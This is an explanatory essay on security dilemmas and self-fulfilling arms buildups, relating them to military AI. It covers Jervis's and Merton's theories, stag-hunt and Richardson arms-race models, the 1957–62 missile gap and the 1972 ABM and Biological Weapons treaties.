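# Security dilemmas in military AI: how arms buildups become self-fulfilling prophecies

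## What a security dilemma is and how a feared threat can become real

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. Scholars of international relations have used the term since the early Cold War to explain how two governments that want only to be safe can end up with large arsenals pointed at each other. People now apply the same reasoning to military artificial intelligence, meaning software that sifts intelligence, proposes targets, steers drones or helps commanders plan. A government builds such systems because it fears that a rival will have them first. The rival notices and builds its own, so the first government has helped create the threat it feared.

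Some buildups don't work like this, because the rival really is planning an attack. A government that treats such a rival as merely nervous will suffer for it. Judging a particular case requires finding out whether the threat was real at the start, whether the response helped create it, who benefited from moving fast, and whether either side could have detected a breach of restraint in time to respond. Most of the theory behind these questions dates from the three decades after the Second World War.

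### The dilemma and the prophecy

The political scientist John Herz, who gave the dilemma its name, began his argument in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above the parties and can protect them. Groups in that position worry about being attacked and dominated, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the others feel less secure, so they prepare for the worst. Because nobody ever feels entirely safe, they have no natural point at which to stop gathering power. Herz thought this "vicious circle" was as old as human society and that the atomic age was its extreme case.

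The British historian Herbert Butterfield described a similar problem in *History and Human Relations* (1951). He emphasized a failure of imagination. A government knows that it means no harm, so it cannot quite feel why anyone would fear it. Robert Jervis, the American political scientist who did most to turn the idea into a working theory, names both men among the idea's modern sources in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001).

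In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Jervis defines the dilemma as a situation in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make others less safe. He contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except burglars. States have few such measures. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever British ministers intended. Even perfect knowledge of a rival's present intentions would not resolve the dilemma, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

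*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948), a sociologist's essay mostly about race relations, is the standard source on how a false fear can come true. It defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief, false when first held, that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Its main illustration is an imaginary solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue frightens more depositors, and within two days the bank fails. Merton also gives the example of two nations whose people come to believe that war between them is "inevitable". The nations' representatives grow apart and answer each "offensive" move with a "defensive" one, stockpiles rise, and the expectation of war helps to bring war about.

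The word "false" in the definition matters because if the bank had been insolvent all along, the rumour would simply have been correct. Once the bank has failed, its failure doesn't reveal whether it was solvent when the rumour began, but the person who spread the rumour can still point to the closed doors as proof. Merton called the result a "reign of error". A defence minister who warned that a rival would arm, armed against it, and then watched it arm is in the same position. The rival now has the weapons, but that doesn't prove the original warning was right.

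Merton mentions the opposite case in a footnote, a "suicidal" prophecy, which changes behaviour so much that the predicted event never happens. Advocates of arming usually have something like this in mind. They warn of an attack, the country arms, and no attack comes. But no attack would come if nobody had planned one, so the absence of an attack doesn't show that arming prevented it.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

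Two officials might disagree about why a rival deployed new missiles a year after their own side did. One might conclude that the rival is frightened and that some reassurance would help, while the other might conclude that the rival is ambitious and that reassurance would make it want more.

The first official believes the spiral model, in which conflict grows because states that want only safety misread each other, so reassurance helps. The second believes the deterrence model, in which conflict grows because an aggressor sees weakness, so arming helps and reassurance harms. Both models go back to Jervis's book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), and in both, misperception makes conflict worse. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017), a course handout based on the book, sets out the steps in each. In a spiral, a government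 threatens or punishes its rival and expects better behaviour. When the behaviour gets worse, the government decides that it was too mild and doubles the threat or punishment. In the deterrence model, the government's mistake is to make a concession. The rival takes this as a sign of fear and asks for more, and when the government finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it and goes too far.

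Intelligent people get into a spiral partly because they assume the other side knows they are peaceful. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, in which Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the alliance, and cited the Bible on the guilty who flee when nobody pursues them. People who reason this way cannot learn that they frighten others, because they take any objection, such as a Soviet objection to the treaty, as evidence of guilt.

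The 1930s strongly support the deterrence model. British leaders thought the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, and their awareness of security dilemmas helped mislead them into treating Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis judged that their policy would have suited a Germany that accepted the existing order, but that it helped destroy Europe.

The choice therefore depends on facts about the rival. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare lists several: whether the rival has large aims beyond those it declares, whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether getting what it wants would strengthen it for the next demand. The handout also notes that some aggressors do not know they are aggressors. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it has aggressive aims, because such a state is only testing whether anyone has noticed, but a state that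 sincerely believes it is the victim will see firmness as an attack.

Jervis argued in 2001 that behaviour alone will rarely show which of the two models is right, because the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. If the motive were easy to tell from the outside, the governments concerned would have noticed that they were in a security dilemma and tried to get out. He therefore turned to the archives. If the spiral model is right, private papers should show that leaders on both sides feared attack, saw their own moves as protecting what they had, and welcomed measures to reduce tension. These leaders should also have passed up chances to expand unless they thought their safety required it.

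When Jervis applied this test to the Cold War, he got a mixed result. Stalin fits the spiral model poorly. It is hard to see what would have reassured him short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe, and he needed foreign enemies to justify repression at home. The arms competition from the mid-1960s seems to fit better, because "nightmares of inferiority" drove both governments more than any hope of gain. Soviet conventional forces in Europe are perhaps the clearest example. Jervis found no reason to think that Soviet leaders seriously contemplated an unprovoked all-out attack after 1950, but they kept an army configured for one. Western leaders had to assume the worst and developed more nuclear options, which threatened the Soviet Union in turn. One rivalry can therefore contain a spiral and a real threat at the same time, so it is more useful to judge each part separately than to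 judge the whole.

Archives open decades too late to help anyone deciding about military AI now, but a weaker kind of test is available in the meantime. Study notes on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki quote advice from Jervis's 1976 book that people debating policy should ask what the adversary could do that would test their view. Merton offers a model of how such a test might work. White trade unionists in his day kept Black workers out of unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Where unions dropped this supposed defence and let them in, Merton reports, the strikebreaking virtually disappeared. The equivalent between states is to take a reassuring step that involves a real sacrifice, then watch closely what the rival does next. If the deterrence model is right, however, a state should not take that step. An easier check is to ask whether third countries with less at stake share the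 fear. Jervis used this check against historians who thought that American leaders had invented the Soviet threat, pointing out that Canadian and West European leaders do not seem to have seen Soviet behaviour any more kindly.

Better understanding would not resolve every security dilemma. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare reserve "spiral" for conflicts driven by misperception and treat "tragic" spirals, which come from security competition, separately. Jervis similarly writes of a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in exchange for safety, but shifting power, new technology or their own high demands for security prevent the exchange. For example, if each side can feel safe only with the larger army, they cannot both feel safe, even if they understand each other's intentions perfectly.

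### Two games with numbers

Game theory can show when a loss of trust is enough to start a buildup. Jervis used two games, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau. In the stag hunt, hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. For states, staying at the post means restraint and chasing the rabbit means arming. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, but their order follows Jervis, and they are the same for both states.

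| What one state does | Payoff if the rival shows restraint | Payoff if the rival arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shows restraint (either game) | 4 | 0 |
| Arms, in the stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Arms, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, let p be the probability a government assigns to its rival showing restraint. The expected payoff is 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p for arming. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p exceeds 2 + p, which means p must exceed 2/3.

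At p = 0.7, restraint is worth 2.8 and arming 2.7, so the government holds back. If an ambiguous report then lowers its trust to 0.6, restraint is worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so it arms. The rival has not changed and would have continued to show restraint. But once it sees the weapons, it can expect 0 from restraint and 2 from arming, so it arms too. Both sides end up with 2 instead of 4, and the government that armed first can say its doubts were justified. Even voicing the doubt may be enough to start this process because, as Jervis points out, a hunter who says aloud that he suspects the others gives them a reason to suspect him.

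The threshold of 2/3 depends on the payoffs. Jervis thought the most important was the 0 that a state gets if it holds back while the other side arms. If that payoff is 1 instead, because a state caught unprepared suffers but recovers, the required trust falls to 1/2. Some American opponents of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb argued along these lines that the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, so it could wait and see. Advocates of the programme thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe, and on that estimate almost no amount of trust would have been enough to justify waiting.

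In the prisoner's dilemma, arming against a restrained rival is worth 5. If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, arming has an expected value of 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, while restraint has an expected value of 4p. Arming is worth more for every possible p. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint gets 5 by arming and 4 by holding back. Trust therefore doesn't change the better choice in a single play, though it can matter if the game repeats and each side can detect arming soon enough.

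Only the stag hunt, then, produces a true self-fulfilling prophecy. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a government that expects its rival to arm is correct from the start, because the rival has the same incentive to arm whatever anyone believes about it. The outcome is just as bad, but no false belief caused it, so preventing it requires changing the payoffs rather than correcting beliefs.

Much of the disagreement about military AI is over whether that number is 3 or 5. If a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance, the number is 5 and governments are in a prisoner's dilemma. If a lead would soon erode, or would consist of systems too unreliable to use, the number is 3 and they are in a stag hunt. Governments can also be wrong about each other's numbers. If two governments are in a stag hunt but one believes the other's number is 5, it will think the other is almost certain to arm. It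 will therefore arm itself, and the other will follow. This is probably the closest equivalent among governments to Merton's bank run.

### Richardson's equations

A game describes a single decision. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and physicist who also pioneered weather forecasting by calculation, wanted to describe how a buildup unfolds over time. He let x and y stand for the arms of two countries and wrote:

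dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand side of the first equation is the rate at which the first country's arms grow. They grow faster the more arms its rival has (ky) and slower the more it already has itself, because weapons are expensive (−ax). The constant g stands for grievance, which is anything that would make the country arm even if its rival were unarmed. The second equation describes the rival in the same way, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

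Arms settle at a steady level if ab is greater than kl, meaning that the restraint from cost outweighs the two countries' reactions to each other. If the cost terms (a and b) and grievance terms (g and h) are all 1, and both reaction terms (k and l) are 0.5, then x equals y at rest by symmetry, so 0 = 0.5x − x + 1 and x = 2. If both reaction terms rise to 0.9, then 0 = 0.9x − x + 1 and x = 10. Arms are five times higher, although neither country has a new grievance. Of those 10 units, 1 comes from the grievance and 9 come from the reaction to the other side's weapons. If both reaction terms reach 1, the condition fails and any remaining grievance makes arms grow without limit.

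Skittishness also makes scares last longer. If a false alarm pushes both countries above their resting level, half of the excess is gone after about 1.4 units of time when reactions are 0.5, but only after about 6.9 when they are 0.9.

Jervis makes the same point in words. When defence costs less than attack, each side can answer the other's increase with a smaller one, so the buildup dies out. He thought Richardson's theory fitted the years before 1914 well, when leaders expected attack to have the advantage and governments reacted sharply to each other's military budgets. The equations are weak because they leave out decision-making. Their coefficients stay fixed as arms levels change, whereas real governments can change how they respond as they argue, learn or lose elections.

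Richardson's equations do help define the loose term "arms race". An arms race is a competitive and unusually fast military buildup in which each side responds to the other, so the reaction terms, k and l, have to account for much of the growth. Two arsenals might also grow side by side because each country's own generals, manufacturers and legislators want them to. In that case g and h would be large and k and l close to zero, but a graph of the arsenals could look just like a race. Some historians explain the Cold War itself in roughly this way, as two sets of domestic politics running in parallel. Rising budgets for military AI in two countries therefore do not by themselves establish that the countries are racing.

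### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argues that the severity of a security dilemma depends on two factors. The first is the offence-defence balance, which is whether the available weapons make it easier to attack or to defend. The second is distinguishability, which is whether an outsider can tell a defensive weapon or posture from an offensive one. Combining the two factors gives four possible worlds.

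| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offence and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous: states that want only safety buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first | A dilemma exists, but a milder one; both sides may find a level of arms they can live with |
| Outsiders can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed; offensive weapons give warning | Doubly stable: states can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

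The balance between offence and defence affects both spending and timing. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, a state can answer a buildup cheaply and a race is avoidable. If the side that strikes first gains a great deal, states in a crisis are under pressure to strike first or to act before they have checked the facts, which is called crisis instability. Nuclear weapons are an unusual case because nobody can defend a city against them. But if both sides have second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate, an attack makes no sense, and the effect is much the same as if defence had the advantage.

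Jervis thought that most of history belongs in the top right of the table, where attacking is harder than defending but the same armies can do both. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left. Its leaders expected a short war that would favour whoever moved first, but trenches and machine guns gave defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if they had understood the technology, they would have been in the doubly stable world at the bottom right. Instead, they believed offence had the advantage and acted on that belief, and their mobilisations left very little time to negotiate.

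The main criticism of the scheme is that the offence-defence balance is hard to measure. Zwetsloot's (2018) *Syllabus*, a reading list on AI and international security, includes a 1998 article by Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann titled "What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?" Jervis also had doubts. Early studies of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had restored the advantage of defence, but later studies disagreed, and he declined to say which were right. Tanks broke through the French lines in 1940, but a proper French tank reserve could have cut off the breakthrough. If experts cannot agree on the balance even after a war, the four worlds are more useful for classifying past cases than for forecasting. Analysts may also be tempted to infer the balance from a war's result and then use it to explain that result.

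The scheme partly survives this criticism, because there is often a record of what generals believed about the balance, and in 1914 that belief, rather than the balance itself, caused the harm. Sceptics have also doubted that offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, after years of disarmament talks between the wars, said that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that a blurred line still has clear ground on both sides. Simon seems to have had the stronger argument, since most delegations agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful to a state planning an attack.

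Software is hard to place on either side of Simon's line. Jervis recognised defensive weapons by physical traits. They cannot move, or move only after long delay, like a fort or a fixed gun, so a state that wants to attack must buy other weapons, which usually takes time and is difficult to hide. A program that identifies aircraft can serve an air-defence battery at home or a force crossing a border. An engineer can copy it to a new site in minutes, and an update can change what it does overnight without altering anything a satellite could photograph. This shortens the warning time that Jervis counted on. The classification still partly works, because the hardware is visible and better guidance software does not turn a short-range interceptor into a long-range one. But where military capability depends mostly on software, a rivalry probably belongs in the top row of the table, where offence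 and defence look alike. Whether it belongs on the left or the right depends on how AI shifts the balance between offence and defence, which Zwetsloot listed in 2018 as a question for research.

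## The missile gap, 1957 to 1962

In the late 1950s, American intelligence agencies could not count the Soviet Union's long-range missiles, even though large rockets ought to be easier to count than copies of a program. For about four years, most of the agencies expected the Soviet Union to build these missiles much faster than the United States, and politicians called the expected American shortfall the missile gap. The forecasts put the greatest danger in 1961, but in the middle of that year the Soviet Union had only four launchers for missiles that could reach the United States.

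### How the belief took hold

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and by early November Soviet rockets had put two Sputnik satellites into orbit. American intelligence had missed the first ICBM tests and the Sputnik launches, as David recounts in *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (2020), so analysts had reason to wonder what else they were missing. In November the Gaither Committee, a panel of outside experts advising President Eisenhower, warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Its report was secret, but newspapers published the main points within weeks.

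The government's forecasts came in National Intelligence Estimates, which give the intelligence agencies' joint judgement and let any agency dissent in a footnote. A special estimate from December 1957 was the least accurate. In it, the agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, which Howard Stoertz drafted in 1968.

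Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, encouraged such fears by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, an in-house CIA history declassified in 2011, reports that the agency accepted this as fact in its 1959 papers, although it had little new evidence. Soviet security was tight, and the U-2 spy plane had photographed only part of a very large country. Analysts therefore decided that a lack of evidence for missile bases did not mean there were none. That was logically correct, but it meant that almost nothing could prove them wrong.

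The slower than expected pace of Soviet missile tests was one piece of evidence against a crash programme. A panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 more test flights between November 1958 and July 1959, but when it met again in August 1959 there had been only 15. The panel concluded that the Soviet pace was "deliberate". Most of the agencies agreed but still expected hundreds of Soviet missiles within a few years.

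### The forecasts and the services behind them

The February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, contained the first year-by-year forecast of launchers. The last column below gives the actual numbers, which Parkinson and Potter take from later CIA analysis.

| Middle of | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
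| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The Air Force's forecast for 1961, the year that mattered most, fell within the other agencies' range, although most accounts blame the Air Force for the gap. The services disagreed about later years. In August 1960, the agencies produced *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, which printed three forecasts because they could not agree on one. The next table shows how their forecasts changed for mid-1963, when the true number would be 91.

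| Date of forecast | CIA or joint figure | Air Force | Army and Navy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | no separate figure |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | 250 | no separate figure |

Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and say that the footnotes supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force owned the bombers of the Strategic Air Command and would own the new Minuteman missile. It forecast that by mid-1961 the Soviet Union could be highly confident of crippling most of the bomber bases. If so, the United States needed many missiles in hardened silos. The Army and Navy forecast that Soviet missiles in 1961 could devastate cities but not the bases. Against that threat, the country mainly needed a modest force that could survive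 and retaliate, and the Navy was building one, the Polaris missile submarine. In *Promise and Power*, a biography of the defence secretary Robert McNamara, Shapley (1993) describes a briefing at which McNamara heard that 200 Polaris missiles would be enough to deter a Soviet attack permanently.

The match is less neat for the Army. It wanted money for ground troops, which a small Soviet missile force would have helped to justify. But it was also developing Nike Zeus, a missile defence system, and a large Soviet force would have helped to justify funding for that.

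A match between a service's estimate and its interests does not prove bad faith. The Air Force reasoned from Soviet doctrine and history that the Kremlin would not settle for deterrence and would want enough missiles to impose its will. The Army replied that the repeated failure to find launch sites was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army had the better argument, since a large programme would have been hard to hide. Roland Inlow, the CIA's leading analyst of Soviet missile deployment, calculated from American experience that such a programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers. In early 1960 an interagency group reviewed about 95 suspected launch areas, including those on a list the Air Force had not shared, and could confirm only the known test range.

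British analysts provide the kind of check Jervis recommended, since they had less at stake in American budgets. They worked from much the same raw intelligence as the Americans and forecast Soviet ICBMs more accurately. But they did poorly on Soviet medium-range missiles, so independence from the Pentagon did not reliably prevent errors, and their different assumptions probably mattered more.

Doubting the gap was politically damaging in Washington. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the intelligence agencies were now judging what Soviet leaders intended to do rather than what they could do. A week later Lyndon Johnson chaired a Senate hearing where members demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed, and Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, faced hostile questioning until the evening. Senators Stuart Symington, Henry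 Jackson, Johnson and John Kennedy supported generals who warned that the bombers were in danger. Three of the four sought the Democratic presidential nomination that year, and Kennedy made the gap a theme of his campaign.

### What the photographs showed

While searching for Soviet missiles, the United States soon lost its best source of intelligence on them. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers, whose targets included suspected ICBM bases at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The United States then stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union.

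Corona, a satellite that dropped capsules of exposed film to earth, replaced the U-2 flights. Its first usable pictures of the Soviet Union arrived in August 1960. They were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. This mattered because, as Stoertz explained in an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (1986), nobody could establish the size of a missile programme without looking at a great deal of territory. By the summer of 1961 analysts could identify missile complexes under construction and, just as usefully, rule out suspected areas.

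A spy and an accident added to the evidence from Corona. In the spring of 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American handlers that the gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev was promoting a programme that hardly existed. In October 1960, a new type of missile had exploded on its pad and killed the commander of the Soviet rocket forces. Analysts slowly pieced this together and realised that a second generation of missiles was on its way. The first, the SS-6, was enormous and ran on supercooled fuel that crews could not store in it for long. Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for something better. American analysts had seen the SS-6 tests continue and reasonably assumed that deployment would follow.

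*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) cut the US intelligence agencies' estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. One of its four reasons was that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability", an inference that Khrushchev's bluff depended on.

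The Soviet threat was real, though. The same estimate credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of NATO countries in Europe, and with bombers that could attack the United States. The error concerned ICBMs, and the United States was ahead in those. McNamara's figures for mid-1961 show 42 American ICBMs, plus 80 missiles on submarines.

### How the number became a thousand

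Within weeks of taking office in January 1961, Kennedy accelerated the Polaris submarine program, and McNamara doubled Minuteman production capacity to 60 missiles a month. Speeding up Polaris made good sense even without a missile gap, because submarines at sea were not vulnerable in the way that bombers parked in the open were.

McNamara drew up his longer-term plan, *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967*, on 23 September 1961, two days after the agencies had cut their estimate. He proposed 900 Minutemen in silos and 100 on railway cars by 1967, while the Air Force wanted 2,300 and 300. Both plans would give the United States roughly the same power to destroy Soviet cities. In the middle case, an American retaliation in 1967 would destroy 79 per cent of urban industrial floor space under either plan. The services' larger forces would do better against military targets,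 but McNamara did not think the difference was worth another $10 billion.

His argument against 2,300 missiles applied almost as well to 1,000. His plan called for American missiles to strike Soviet bomber bases and missile sites after a Soviet attack, as well as to threaten cities, so the number of targets depended on the number of Soviet missiles. For 1967 he allowed for between 400 and 1,100 hardened Soviet launch sites, though he acknowledged that there was no evidence the Soviet Union was hardening any. In his memorandum he also estimated that the Soviet Union currently had 25 to 50 launchers, above the range the agencies had just agreed on.

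Taylor, another of Kennedy's advisers, told him in *FY 1963 Defense Budget Issues*, a memorandum of 13 November 1961, that most of those who had reviewed the plan thought it went beyond what could be justified on purely military grounds, particularly given the new intelligence. Two White House advisers, Jerome Wiesner and Carl Kaysen, thought 400 missiles or fewer might be enough. According to Shapley, McNamara replied at a White House meeting that autumn that a thousand was "the lowest I can go and still get it past Congress". That number seemed restrained beside the Air Force's formal request for 3,000 and the 10,000 that one of its generals told Kennedy he needed.

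The United States could safely have ordered fewer missiles than McNamara planned and kept the production lines open in case it needed more. McNamara wrote that if the Soviet Union built more than expected, the United States would find out in time to respond. A new Minuteman took about 26 months from order to deployment, and the agencies believed that a Soviet missile complex took 18 months to two years to build and that they would detect a major construction programme. The margin was thin, but the United States already had more missiles than the Soviet Union, and hundreds of heavy bombers, to protect it during any delay. However, Congress and much of the public expected the number of missiles to keep rising, and Taylor warned Kennedy that even McNamara's plan might seem too small to them.

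### Did the fear make itself true?

The Soviet Union did eventually build a large missile force, going from 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963 to more than 1,000 by the end of the decade and about 1,500 by 1972, when the United States had 1,054. How much of this growth did the American buildup cause?

Some American officials saw the risk beforehand. McNamara rejected a force capable of disarming the Soviet Union in a first strike partly because it might provoke an arms race. In his memorandum, Taylor asked whether building a larger force than was needed to retaliate against cities might cause a Soviet increase that would not otherwise happen, and conceded that nobody could answer with confidence. It was also hard for Soviet leaders to distinguish a force meant for retaliation from one meant for a first strike, because an accurate missile meant to hit Soviet launchers after a Soviet attack can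 also hit them before one. The American war plan McNamara inherited included an option for a pre-emptive strike with 3,423 nuclear weapons.

Events in 1961 and 1962 fit the idea that Soviet leaders were reacting to the American buildup. In August 1961 Khrushchev broke a moratorium on nuclear tests. Shapley cites a 1966 MIT study that concluded the main military reason was America's faster production of missiles and bombers. In October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced American superiority in a public speech, which ended the Soviet bluff. A year later Khrushchev was putting medium-range missiles in Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government, but many historians also see an attempt to make up cheaply for the ICBMs he lacked. After he had to withdraw them, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be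 able to do this to his country again. In a 1967 speech, McNamara said that better information would have led the United States to build fewer missiles, and that the Soviet buildup was partly a reaction to the American one.

The main difficulty for this account is that the Soviet programme began more than a year before Kennedy took office. The September 1961 estimate reasoned that a missile in flight tests that year must have been in design by 1958, and it dated the start of construction at Yur'ya to the autumn of 1959. It judged that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. Penkovsky, who called the gap a hoax, nevertheless warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles, because the party was directing the whole economy towards the work. There are also signs of domestic pressure. The Soviet Union was testing two new missiles at once,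 possibly as competing designs, and clandestine sources reported that the Soviet army was pressing for its own medium-range missiles.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist whose studies of vulnerable bomber bases had contributed to the original alarm, raised a different objection in the 1970s. He argued that after 1962 American forecasts usually underestimated future Soviet deployments, and that Soviet forces kept growing while American spending on strategic weapons fell. If each side had simply been responding to the other, the Soviet buildup should have slowed when the American one did.

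Neither objection rules out an American influence. The Soviet plans of 1958 were older than Minuteman, but the United States already had a far larger bomber force when they were made. A country that starts behind may also keep building after its rival stops, to catch up. And "several hundred" is far fewer than 1,500. According to the same estimate, Soviet goals for the years up to 1966 would depend partly on how many hardened missile sites the United States built, and Soviet leaders had probably not yet decided on them. Early plans and domestic pressure seem to explain why there was a Soviet buildup at all, while American superiority and the humiliation over Cuba may well explain part of its size. How large a part is still uncertain, because the evidence about Soviet intentions in 1961 comes mostly from American analysts who had just been badly wrong.

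By Merton's definition, the missile gap was at most a partial self-fulfilling prophecy. The belief in a gap was false when people first held it, and it started a buildup, but the Soviet lead that Americans feared for 1961 never arrived. When the Soviet Union did pull ahead in ICBM numbers at the end of the decade, the United States had long since secured its own forces. The spiral model also fits Soviet behaviour only in part, because Khrushchev was trying to look more dangerous than he was. His secrecy and boasting helped him in the short run but later left him facing an American force built partly to match missiles he didn't have.

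Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap within months, but by then the missiles had factories, Air Force units and congressional supporters. Shapley writes that in 1962, just as McNamara was concluding that the buildup had to stop, the Air Force was still using his doctrine of striking military targets to ask for more missiles. The thousandth Minuteman went on alert in 1967, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*, six years after the agencies had withdrawn the forecasts that first made it seem necessary.

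## Two arms treaties of 1972: missile defences and biological weapons

The satellites that ended the missile gap also made a new kind of agreement possible, because each superpower could now count most of the other's missiles without permission. In the spring of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed two arms treaties within seven weeks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles and lasted thirty years. The Biological Weapons Convention, which many other countries also signed, banned germ weapons, but the Soviet Union violated it from the start. Neither treaty gave inspectors access to the other side's territory, so each side had to check compliance largely through what it could see without them.

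### Why a shield looked like a threat

Missile defences alarmed governments that relied on second-strike capability, even though such defences at first seem to threaten only attackers. Those governments' safety depended on their own missiles getting through. As the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) explains, a country facing a new missile defence has a reason to build more offensive weapons to overwhelm it.

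Some invented numbers show how strong that reason could be. Suppose a country must be able to land 200 warheads on its rival to deter it, and expects to lose four-fifths of its force in a surprise attack. It therefore needs 1,000 warheads. If the rival then builds 500 interceptors that can each stop one warhead, the country needs 700 warheads to survive the attack, and therefore an arsenal of 3,500. The rival may have wanted only to protect its cities, but it now faces more than three times as many warheads. Real interceptors missed far more often, but a cautious planner had to assume that the other side's would work.

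President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Article III let each country put 100 interceptors on 100 launchers within 150 kilometres of its capital. Each could have a second site to protect a field of missile silos, until a protocol limited each to one site from 1976. The treaty also banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. A hundred interceptors could do little against more than a thousand missiles, and both governments intended this. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, each country left itself open to the other's retaliatory missiles.

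Each side checked the other's compliance using what Article XII calls "national technical means", meaning its own satellites, radars and listening posts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* lists two supporting promises: not to interfere with the other side's monitoring, and not to deliberately hide things from it. A joint commission dealt with complaints.

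Satellites were well suited to this job because a nationwide defence needs radars to guide its interceptors, and in those years such radars were the size of large buildings and took years to construct. The treaty therefore restricted radars as well as missiles. According to the U.S. Department of State's analysis of the text, this kept either country from building big radars for another stated purpose and later using them as the base of a national defence. The treaty also barred both countries from converting anti-aircraft systems to shoot down missiles.

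American satellites detected one serious breach. In 1983 they photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. Soviet officials claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted it broke the treaty, and it never went into operation.

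Earlier talks on banning all nuclear tests had broken down over inspections, which offered assurance but also gave inspectors a chance to spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach about AI, recalls that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Partly because of this gap, the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes.

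Missiles had posed a similar problem. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe describe an American proposal of 1964 to freeze the number of ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known pads. American analysts could now tell them apart, and negotiators stopped demanding inspections. Many historians credit better satellites for this change. Vaynman and Volpe give more credit to the visible differences between missiles and space rockets, though the Americans still needed satellites to see them.

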